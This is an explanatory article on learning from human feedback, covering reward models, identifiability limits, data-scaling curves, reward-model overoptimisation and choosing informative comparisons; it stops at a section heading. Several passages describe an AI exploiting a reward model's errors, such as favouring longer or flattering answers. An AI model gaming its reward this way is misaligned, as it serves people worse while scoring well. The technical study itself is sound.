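# When more human feedback stops narrowing down what an AI should value

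## How feedback narrows the possibilities, and what it means for it to stop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for teaching AI systems to behave as people want. People pick the better of two outputs. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the developer trains the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers use this method because most of what people want from an AI system is hard to write as a formula but fairly easy to recognise.

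Each answer counts against some accounts of what people value. At some point further answers may stop doing so. This may be because only the right account is left, or because several rival accounts remain and no further answer of the same kind bears on which is right. In the second case, the AI will still end up acting on one of them, and it may be the wrong one.

### From comparisons to a reward model

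The modern form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on tasks for which nobody had a scoring rule. It is hard, for example, to write a rule that scores how well a robot scrambles an egg from its sensor readings. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. About an hour of such answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

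The robot was maximising an estimated reward function. Reinforcement learning describes an environment as a set of states and a set of actions. At each step the agent, meaning the AI in training, is in some state s and takes some action a, which leads to a new state. A reward function r(s, a) gives a number for how good it is to take that action in that state. The agent's task is to collect the largest total reward over all its steps, often with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Language models fit the same scheme. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action, so each response to a prompt has a single reward.

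Nobody observes these rewards. Developers observe choices, and they need an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. For two outputs A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), it sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the rewards are equal, each choice has a 50% chance of being picked. If A's reward is higher by 1, people pick A about 73% of the time; if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting who will win from the gap between two players' scores. For video clips, Christiano and colleagues added up the rewards of the steps in each clip and used the two totals in the formula. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since raters still make mistakes when one clip is plainly better.

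Training a reward model means adjusting the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example responses, which OpenAI's language model GPT-3 learned to imitate. Then they ranked between four and nine responses to each of many prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons, so some 33,000 prompts produced a large amount of data. The reward model was itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number as the score. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the AI to maximise this score minus a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the AI's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as. The reward model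 is only an approximation, and an AI that trains against it without such a restraint can end up exploiting its errors.

It worked well enough that the contractors preferred the outputs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Developers still pay for comparisons, and Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Lambert gives, as one of the core intuitions for why the data is worth the money, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

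The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference r(A) − r(B), so rewards of 5 and 4 predict exactly the same choices as rewards of 105 and 104, and no number of comparisons will show which pair is correct. Ouyang and colleagues chose between them by convention, shifting the scores until the contractors' own responses averaged zero. This ambiguity is harmless, because adding 100 to every score does not change which response scores highest. But it shows that even in the simplest setting, unlimited data can leave more than one possible reward function. This matters if the remaining functions would lead the AI to behave differently.

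### The version space

*Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) describes learning from examples as a process of elimination. The learner starts with every rule under consideration and removes those that conflict with each new example. The rules that still fit all the data make up the version space. Mitchell applied this method in a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy, but it also works for preference comparisons if the candidates are reward functions.

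Suppose an AI assistant answers medical questions, and each question can be graded for risk from 1 to 1,024. The assistant can give a plain reply or a cautious one that sends the user to a doctor. The developer does not know how much caution people want, so starts with 1,024 candidate rules, each with a different threshold. Under rule 1, the cautious reply is better at every level of risk; under rule 2, it is better from level 2 upwards; and under rule 1,024, it is better only at level 1,024.

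The developer shows someone both replies to a question at level 512. If the person picks the cautious reply, the threshold is 512 or below, and if they pick the plain one, it is above 512. Either way, 512 rules remain. Asking about the middle of the remaining range each time leaves 256 rules, then 128, and only one after ten answers in total. A developer who instead started at level 1 and worked upwards could need 1,023 answers to get down to one rule. Experiments are needed to measure how many answers careful choice of questions saves in real systems.

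We can add two more rules to the list, both of which make the plain reply better at every level of risk, even the highest. The assistant also looks after a clinic's files, and the two rules differ on whether it should ask before deleting a record. If the person never wants the cautious reply, eleven well-placed answers will rule out all 1,024 of the original rules and leave these two. More answers about medical replies will not separate them, however many the person gives.

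*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof that bears on how badly off the developer is at that point. Suppose two possible worlds generate exactly the same data, but the right action differs between them. Any procedure that uses only those data will pick the wrong action at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. The procedure receives the same input in both worlds, so its chance of choosing each action is the same in both. The chances of choosing the two right actions cannot add up to more than one, so at least one of them is a half or less. This holds however much data of the same kind the developer collects.

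The proof covers data that a system passively receives. It doesn't apply if the system gets a direct and reliable statement of preference, or has good reason to think that one of the two worlds is impossible. In the clinic, a single question about deleting records would be enough. Whether the developer can tell the two worlds apart therefore depends on which questions they can ask people. In offline RLHF, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the developer has only a fixed set of past comparisons; in online RLHF, the developer can collect new ones along the way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that comparisons identify the reward only partially, and only within the range of comparisons that the data cover.

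### When the answers are noisy

Real people's answers are less reliable than those in the example. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Eliminating every rule that conflicts with an answer is therefore a poor policy, since one mistaken answer would permanently remove the correct rule. The usual remedy is to give each candidate rule a probability, which rises when the person gives an answer that the rule made likely and falls when they give one it made unlikely.

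It is still possible to measure how much a question is worth before asking it. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use this formula:

I(θ; Y | x, D) = H(Y | x, D) − E[H(Y | x, θ)]

Here x is the question, Y is the answer not yet given, and D is all the data so far. θ (theta) is the unknown reward function, which could be any of the candidates. H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Y | x, D) is how unpredictable the answer is given the data so far, and H(Y | x, θ) is how unpredictable it would still be to someone who knew that θ was the true reward function. E averages that second quantity over the candidates, weighting each by its current probability. Subtracting this average from H(Y | x, D) gives I, the number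 of bits of information that the answer should provide about θ.

In the threshold example with its original 1,024 rules, the two possible answers to the first question are equally likely, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. Anyone who knew the right rule could predict the answer with certainty, leaving 0 bits. The question therefore gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit of information. Picking out one of 1,024 equally likely rules takes 10 bits, so ten such answers are enough.

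Noise reduces how much information each answer gives about which candidate is right. Suppose two candidates are equally likely, and answer A has a 90% chance under one and a 10% chance under the other. The answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who knew the right candidate would still face about 0.47 bits, so the question provides about 0.53 bits of information. Now suppose answer A has a 50% chance under both candidates. The answer still has 1 bit of uncertainty, but knowing the right candidate would not help predict it, so the question provides 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A developer who asked about whatever seemed most uncertain could use a whole budget on such questions. Houlsby and colleagues instead look for questions on which each candidate makes a confident prediction but the predictions differ.

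Feedback has stopped narrowing the possibilities when I is zero for every question the developer can ask. This happens when all the surviving candidates predict the same answer probabilities for each of those questions. If each answer depends only on the question and the true reward function, the condition is permanent. An answer that every candidate considered equally likely doesn't change how probable each candidate is, so I is still zero for the next question.

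In practice, nobody can compute I exactly for a large neural network, because that would require listing every reward function the network might have learned. As a stand-in, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on overlapping samples of the data and asked people about the clips on which those models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made performance worse.

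### What more data can remove

Textbooks usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the common view that collecting more samples reduces uncertainty about which model is right, while only measuring more features of each case reduces randomness in the outcomes. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) argues that the first kind combines two situations that call for opposite responses, and proves that one can occur without the other. There are therefore three kinds of uncertainty to define.

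Noise is the randomness that would remain in people's answers even if one knew the true reward function. For example, someone torn between two replies may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. What counts as noise depends partly on what the developer records. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. This disagreement looks like randomness in a dataset that does not record who answered, but recording their identities would reveal a stable difference between the two users.

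Uncertainty is sample-reducible if more data from the same source would remove it. A developer who does not yet know whether the threshold is 300 or 700 has this kind of uncertainty, and should keep asking about medical replies.

Mechanism-reducible uncertainty is uncertainty that only data from a different source or situation can remove. The rule about deleting records is one example. Young gives a starker one, in which a hidden switch is equally likely to be on or off and observations can come from two places. Observations from the first place are fair coin tosses whatever the switch's position, while a single observation from the second reveals it. Advice to collect more data without changing the source would be bad here, because no amount of data from the first place would reduce the uncertainty, even though it can be removed.

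A worse possibility is that no behaviour can settle what a person wants. Suppose someone keeps picking the cautious reply. They may want caution and choose well, or they may want bluntness but have a quirk that makes them choose the opposite every time. If the quirk is steady enough, both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation anyone could arrange. To choose between them, the developer needs an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want, and observing more choices cannot supply it.

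### Slow progress, a true halt and a wrong answer

Developers can't see the version space directly, so they typically look at a learning curve, which plots the reward model's accuracy on comparisons it wasn't trained on against the number of comparisons used in training. If the curve goes flat, there are at least three possible explanations.

Progress that seems to have stopped may only be slow. Suppose only rules 700 and 701 are left in the threshold example. They disagree only about questions at level 700. If questions arrive at random levels, one in 1,024 is informative, and there is a 61% chance that the developer will learn nothing from the next 500 answers. The developer might naturally give up then, which would be a mistake, at least if the last step matters. Young points out that a flat stretch cannot prove that progress has stopped, because uncertainty that shrinks slowly enough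 looks flat in any finite amount of data.

Noise makes the curve even harder to read. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on the choices of contractors whose answers were in the training data, the models predicted 72.4% of them correctly. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but even if we treat them as interchangeable, the highest score a model could reach depends on how their disagreements are spread across pairs. If they choose by coin toss on some pairs and agree on all the rest, a perfect reward model would score 72.6%, and these models had almost reached that limit. If every pair instead divides the contractors in the same proportion, a perfect model would score about 84%, and these models still had plenty to learn.

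In the case of the two rules about clinic records, feedback has truly stopped narrowing the possibilities. The reward model can predict preferences between medical replies as well as anyone could, and the curve will stay flat however long the developer waits. The curve doesn't show that a question about files is still open, because the fresh comparisons used for testing are also about medical replies.

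The remaining possibility is that feedback has converged on a wrong answer. Lambert lists several biases that commonly pass from raters into the finished model, including a preference for longer answers and for answers that flatter the user's existing beliefs. Suppose people would, on reflection, want caution from level 700 upwards, but raters pick the cautious reply from level 650 because the cautious replies happen to be longer. The developer asks the same well-placed questions as before. The fifth is at level 672, where the raters choose the cautious reply, and this eliminates the correct rule from the version space. After five more answers, only rule 650 is left.

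This looks like a complete success by every internal measure. Only one candidate rule remains, no available question would provide more information, and the rule predicts new comparisons perfectly because the people who supply them also like long answers. More answers from the same raters would only make the developer more confident. Finding the error would require comparing the result with a source that doesn't share the bias, such as raters who judge replies of matched length, but a learning curve that has flattened at a high level gives people little reason to look for such a source.

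## Reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons: the shape of the learning curve

A flattening learning curve is easiest to study when a right answer certainly exists. With human raters, nobody has a copy of their true reward function to check against. Researchers therefore often replace the raters with a gold reward model, a large reward model whose scores count as the truth by definition. They use it to label pairs of responses, train smaller reward models on those labels, and check the smaller models against the gold scores.

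In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to score responses. They took 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of chatbot conversations, about a third of them on coding, and had a language model write 600 responses to each. Pairing off the responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. The basic version of the experiment had no noise, so the response with the higher gold score always won. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

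The test used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. In best-of-N selection, the reward model scores N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Aouad and colleagues looked up the gold scores of the selected responses. A larger N includes more good responses, but also more bad ones that the reward model may overrate, so they tried many values of N and kept the best average gold score for each amount of training data.

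### How fast the gains shrink

They fitted four simple curves of the form a + b·f(M) to the results of ten noiseless models with 0.6 billion parameters, where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are adjustable. R² is the share of the variation in the results that a curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. The last column, calculated from the formulas, gives the total number of comparisons a developer would need to repeat the gain made between 600 and 300,000.

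| f(M) | R² | Comparisons needed for the same gain again |
|---|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 | 1.2 billion |
| log M | 0.990 | 150 million |
| √M | 0.803 | 1.1 million |
| M | 0.571 | 600,000 |

Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √ln M from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by the same amount again, to 4.57, would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, 4,000 times as many as the largest model had. The second 150,000 comparisons add less than a tenth of the total gain, so the right half of the curve looks almost level on a linear scale. Another 600 comparisons raise √ln M about 470 times as much for a developer who has 600 as for one who has 299,400.

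Returns shrank this fast even though the target was fully determined. The gold reward model gives each response a single score, and every label in these runs was correct. A developer should therefore expect a flattening curve even when people's values are definite, so the flattening is not evidence that those values are undetermined.

The exact formula is less certain than the general shape. For the small model, log M fits the results almost as well as √log M (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), and a statistical test could not distinguish the two. For the two larger models without noise, √log M predicted the results significantly better. The choice matters for extrapolation because the two formulas differ by a factor of eight on how much data the next equal gain would require. The data do rule out anything close to growth in proportion to M or √M.

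Aouad and colleagues also ran a noisy version, in which the gold reward model's choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula. This flipped 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. √log M still fit the curve well, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, log M fit slightly better, with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951 under best-of-N selection. The figures were 0.949 and 0.947 under a second method, which gives each response a probability that rises exponentially with its score, as an idealised form of reinforcement learning would. These differences are too small to mean much. The more interesting result is that the curve kept its shape with a third of the labels flipped, but the flips were random and fell mostly on pairs with similar gold scores. A shared bias, like the preference for long replies in the earlier example, would not average out as these flips did.

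### Why the gains follow a logarithm

Aouad and colleagues derived the formula from a simplified model of the problem before testing it. In the model, there is a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between responses in the pool, chosen without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. An AI that chose at random would earn μ on average, so the question is how far above μ the comparisons can raise that average.

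M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing an unseen one earns μ on average. Of the responses in the comparisons, at most 2pM on average suit the prompt. The AI's best option is to pick the highest-scoring of these, or an unseen response if they all score below μ. Let Z be the amount by which the highest of these scores exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Even if the comparisons revealed the exact gold score of every response in them, the AI's expected gain over μ couldn't exceed E[Z], the average of Z.

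To bound E[Z], take any positive number t and consider e^(tZ). The exponential of the largest term in a list is no bigger than the sum of the exponentials of all the terms. For a Gaussian reward R, the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is e^(t²σ²/2). Adding up at most 2pM such terms on average, plus 1 for the fallback, gives

E[e^(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM·e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2)

By Jensen's inequality, e^(t·E[Z]) is no larger than E[e^(tZ)]. Taking logarithms and dividing by t then gives

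E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t, so we can choose the t that minimizes the right-hand side, which is t = √(2·log(1 + 2pM))/σ. The two terms are then equal and add up to σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

A second limit comes from K, the largest KL divergence from the starting AI that the developer allows. A standard inequality says that the average of any quantity f under the trained AI is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting AI. If f is t(R − μ), with R now the reward of the response the AI chooses, this becomes

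t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and again choosing the best t gives a gain of at most σ√(2K). Both limits apply at once, so

gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The data term comes from picking the best of a growing set of Gaussian draws. The chance that a draw lands x standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), so it takes around e^(x²/2) draws to see one. The best of N draws therefore lies roughly √(2·ln N) standard deviations above the mean when N is large. The best of 10 draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.51, the best of 1,000 averages 3.24 and the best of 10,000 averages 3.85. Each comparison adds at most two draws to the set, and each new record takes many more draws to reach than the last.

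K has a similar interpretation. Best-of-N selection has a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N, so a budget of K allows a choice among very roughly e^K responses. At N = 8,192, the divergence is about 8. The formula therefore suggests raising K in step with log(pM). A smaller K misses good responses that the data could have identified, while a larger K lets the AI exploit the reward model's errors.

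Aouad and colleagues show that one method comes close to the upper limit. It takes about √(2M) responses, compares every pair among them, and chooses the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt, limiting the choice to what K allows. The logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm of the original number, so for large amounts of data this method comes within a factor of √2 of the limit. With noisy labels, ranking the responses by the share of comparisons they win gives the same growth, though this growth may take more data to appear.

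The theory simplifies learning heavily. Real reward models pick up features that carry over to new responses, and the theory reduces this to the single number p. If comparisons were informative only about the responses in them, the measured gain would have been about zero, because almost none of the test responses can have appeared in the training data. The Gaussian assumption was only roughly right. Aouad and colleagues plotted gold scores for four of the test prompts, and all four plots had a longer tail on the low side. The theory makes a logarithmic curve unsurprising, but the measurements are the better reason to believe in it, and they do not yet cover human raters or an AI trained by reinforcement learning.

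### Earlier curves

In experiments with human raters, accuracy had already been found to grow slowly with more data. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, while each doubling of the reward model's size raised it by about 1.8. This fixed gain per doubling of the data is the log M curve. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds about 3.3 points, and another 3.3 would require a total of 512,000. Labelling the original data had already taken thousands of hours. Disagreement among raters also limits how accurate a reward model can be, and the larger models were beginning to approach the accuracy of a single human.

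Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that Aouad and colleagues later enlarged. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 comparisons, and reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, but with more they all improved. A learning curve can therefore be flat at the beginning as well, and a developer who stopped after 1,500 comparisons would have missed the improvement. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for how the gains depend on the amount of data, which the √log M law is meant to provide.

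Aouad and colleagues updated their models once per 600 comparisons and went through the data only once, so their smallest dataset allowed a single update and their largest allowed 500. Some of the improvement could therefore come from longer training. In an earlier experiment, Gao and colleagues found that going through the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, whereas four times as much new data helped substantially. If the same is true of the newer models, their improvement came from the additional data.

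It also matters what the new data consist of. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 maths questions, where each solution is simply right or wrong. They increased the data either by adding questions or by sampling more solutions per question, from 5 up to 40. For a dataset of a given size, having more questions worked better. Aouad and colleagues also enlarged their data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their curve probably describes the more favourable way to grow a dataset. A developer who kept collecting comparisons on the same few prompts would likely see gains shrink sooner. (Choosing individual questions for how informative they are is a further way to get more from each answer.)

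An average curve can also look flat while the model is still learning. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using votes as the measure of preference. The models reached 82% accuracy very early on pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer, and stayed near there. Where voters had preferred the shorter one, accuracy started at 57% and kept rising with the logarithm of the data. Most pairs were of the first kind, and a developer who looked only at those would have concluded that training was finished. Stopping at 12 million pairs would also have missed a sudden drop in the training error of the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, at about 12.6 million.

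The same data can give a flat curve for one model and a rising one for another. On six tests with objectively correct answers, Wang and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not learn to generalise on any, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved with more data on all six. More data did not help any of the models on tests of subjective preference. Part of the reason may be that some of those tests favour long, heavily formatted answers, and the models relied less on length and formatting as training went on. But adjusting for style did not make scores rise with more data, and Wang and colleagues leave the explanation open.

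### From accuracy to reward

Some of these curves show accuracy on comparisons held out of training, and others show the reward achieved after optimisation, which is how good the outputs are once a developer has selected or trained for a high score. The two measures can diverge because held-out comparisons are mostly between typical outputs, while optimisation favours the outputs that the reward model scores highest, where its overestimates are concentrated.

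Suppose each of the reward model's scores is the gold score plus an independent random error, and both are Gaussian with the same spread. The reward model will then agree with the gold scores on 75% of pairs, which sounds respectable. But if the developer picks an output that scores 2 points above average, we should expect only 1 of those points to be real. In this example, selecting harder still never makes the output worse. In Gao and colleagues' experiment it did. As they optimised harder, the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting AI, these formulas fit the gold score:

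best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. More training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold score mainly to the AI moving outside the range of outputs that the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better within that range, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores far beyond the point where extra length helps.

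The KL penalty from the previous section was a limited defence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. Overoptimization also occurs when developers train the AI directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

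The decline also appears when real people judge the output. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of AIs to raise the score from an early version of their reward model by different amounts, then asked raters to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to the raters' preferences. The peak is hard to find because the reward model's score can keep rising after quality has started to fall. Aouad and colleagues could pick the best N for each model because they had the gold scores. Without gold scores, a developer would have to keep collecting new human judgements to know when to stop.

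A plateau in the AI's performance may therefore have little to do with how much feedback the developer has collected. When Hou and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but results on maths and coding tests improved quickly and then levelled off. Using the same kind of reward model to pick the best of several responses gave much larger gains than training on those responses, so the reward model contained useful information that the training did not use.

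Higher accuracy does not guarantee a better AI either. In an experiment in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good AIs after reinforcement learning. The AIs were significantly worse when the reward model was built from a different base model (a pretrained language model) than the AI in training, or had learned from different prompts. Accuracy also does not measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) treats the variance of the scores across the AI's own outputs as a separate property to measure. A reward model could rank every pair correctly and still give all the outputs nearly the same score, which would leave reinforcement learning little signal to learn from.

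### When extra comparisons add nothing

The growth laws above assume that new comparisons are as good as the old ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested cases where this assumption may not hold. They trained one reward model on each of several dozen public preference datasets, and another on all of them combined. The best single dataset gave an average score of 69.4 across seven benchmarks, and the combined data gave 68.9. In another test, 12 million additional uncurated pairs failed to improve on a reward model trained on their small starting set, whereas slowly shrinking returns would have predicted some improvement.

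Liu and colleagues blame narrow coverage, machine-generated labels and weak quality control, and their results support them at least on the labels. They had people carefully check a small set of pairs, then had language models label more pairs using the checked ones as examples. They trained reward models on the results and used them to filter the remaining data. When the filter's choice differed from the original label, they flipped the label, and human judges agreed with the flipped version in 92% of a sample of these cases. Some datasets also conflicted with the rest. A reward model trained only on a set of comparisons about harmlessness matched people's general preferences 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding such data to a pool can cancel the effect of the other data.

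Curation made the curve steeper. Over eight rounds of adding data, the average score rose from 70.0 to 72.2 with the original labels, from 71.0 to 79.0 when Liu and colleagues removed doubtful pairs, and from 73.0 to 83.0 when they also put back pairs with corrected labels. Filtering with language models and a reward model, but without human-checked examples, raised it only from 71.0 to 74.2. The improvement carried over to optimisation. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 40.9 on four tests after training against the best curated reward model, compared with 34.4 for the better of the team's two older reward models.

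Human feedback helped much more when raters had guidance and tools. In a smaller comparison, Liu and colleagues started from a reward model that scored 71.0 and had the same people check three similar sets of pairs. When raters saw only the conversation and the two responses, the score rose by 0.4 points. It rose by 1.1 points when they also had notes on the task and on what a good answer should contain, and by 3.2 points when they also had search engines and other tools for checking facts and running code. For a developer whose learning curve has flattened, helping raters give better answers may be cheaper than paying for many more of the same kind.

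## Choosing which comparisons to ask for: Google DeepMind's exploration experiment

Most of the learning curves in the previous section came from comparisons between randomly drawn responses. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested an algorithm that chooses the comparisons as it learns. With fewer than 20,000 answers from a simulated rater, their language model did as well as one that had learned from 200,000 answers in the standard way.

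### What choosing saves in the threshold example

The medical assistant example in the first section shows how much choosing questions well could, in principle, reduce the number needed. Ten well-chosen questions were enough to find at which of 1,024 risk levels people start to prefer a cautious reply.

Suppose instead that the questions come at random risk levels. For simplicity, we can treat risk as a continuous scale on which every threshold is equally likely. After n answers, the threshold must lie in the gap between the highest level at which the person chose the plain reply and the lowest level at which they chose the cautious one. The average width of this gap, as a share of the scale, equals the chance that one more point picked at random on the scale would land in it.

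There are now n + 2 random points: the n questions, the true threshold and the extra point. The extra point is in the gap exactly when no question lies between it and the threshold, which makes the two neighbours. There are (n + 2)(n + 1)/2 possible pairs of points, of which n + 1 are neighbours, so

average surviving share = (n + 1) ÷ [(n + 2)(n + 1)/2] = 2/(n + 2)

Narrowing the range to 1/1,024 takes 2,046 random questions but only ten chosen ones. Ten more chosen questions would narrow it to about one part in a million, a reduction that would take about 2 million random questions.

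After 2,000 answers to random questions, the next random question has only about a one in 1,000 chance of ruling out any candidates, but a well-placed question would still rule out half of those that remain.

### From removing volume to asking answerable questions

Roboticists chose comparisons this way well before developers tried it on large language models. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) wanted to learn how people want a car to drive. Their program generated pairs of trajectories for a simulated car, and people picked the better one. It designed each pair so that the answer would remove as much volume as possible from the space of candidate reward functions. This approach found the desired reward function faster than methods that did not select their comparisons.

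Since people's answers are noisy, an answer rarely eliminates a candidate. A candidate that gave the answer a probability of P keeps a fraction P of its weight. Volume removal picks the question with the largest expected loss of weight, E[1 − P]. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in this rule in *Asking Easy Questions*. With two options, the expected loss can't be more than one half. An excellent question, on which half the candidates confidently predict one answer and half the other, reaches this maximum. Comparing a trajectory with itself also reaches it, but is useless because every candidate gives each answer a 50% chance, so all of them lose half their weight and their relative weights don't change. According to Bıyık and colleagues, the rule had worked in practice because the search for the best question usually got stuck on a more useful one first.

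Nearly identical options cause a similar problem. If a robot's ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, a robot following the rule would ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, though nobody watching could tell the two apart. Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with the information formula from the first section, which assigns zero value to a comparison between identical options. The robot learned faster in simulations, and people found its questions easier to answer.

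They also proposed giving each question a penalty, for example for the person's time, and stopping when even the best question is worth less than its penalty. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, added demonstrations, in which the person shows the robot what to do. They proved that collecting demonstrations first and then choosing questions gives at least as much information as the reverse order, because the demonstrations help the robot choose better questions.

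### Four ways to collect 200,000 comparisons

Asghari and colleagues started from a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's language model Gemma, which had already learned to imitate example responses. They simulated the rater with a gold reward model, built from the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It picked between two responses at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula.

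The prompts came from an internal Google DeepMind collection and covered subjects such as coding, science and summarising. Asghari and colleagues used 200,000 for training, with one comparison each, and another 2,000 for tuning and testing. They then compared the trained model with the starting model on 1,000 unseen prompts. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated rater would prefer the trained model's response, so 50% means no improvement.

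They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Which model writes the responses | When training happens | Which pair the rater sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | After all the comparisons are in | A random pair |
| Periodic | The latest model | From scratch after every 25,600 comparisons | A random pair |
| Online | The current model | After every 64 comparisons | A random pair out of 16 responses |
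| Information-directed | The current model | After every 64 comparisons | The pair out of 16 with the most varied predictions |

In online training, performance was known to collapse after a certain number of updates. The training signal for a response is the reward model's estimate of the chance that it beats another response, minus one half. Responses that are likely to lose therefore get a negative signal and become less probable. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal, and the collapse no longer occurred. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model also helped, but gave worse results than the nudge.

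The fourth algorithm needs an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to choose questions. A reward model's head is the small part at the end that outputs the score. Asghari and colleagues added 100 alternative heads, each of which adds the outputs of two small networks to the main score. One network has random weights that never change, and the other learns from the comparisons. Training the second network largely cancels the effect of the random one where data are plentiful, so the 100 heads make similar predictions there, but their random differences remain where data are scarce. The extra heads increased the number of parameters by well under 5%. Because they share most of the network, however, they can agree and still be wrong.

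Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, each of the 100 heads estimates the probability that the rater will prefer the first response. The algorithm then shows the rater the pair whose estimates have the highest variance. If half the heads estimate 90% and half estimate 10%, the variance is 0.16. If they all estimate 50%, the variance is 0 and the algorithm avoids the pair.

Variance stands in for the information formula. If the heads are equally likely candidates, a standard inequality guarantees that the number of bits the answer provides is at least 2.9 times the variance. In the 90% and 10% case, the guaranteed minimum is 0.46 bits, and the exact figure is 0.53.

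One prompt was a request to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them would reveal little more than a preference in wording. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which classify the comment differently.

### A tenfold gain and a projected thousandfold one

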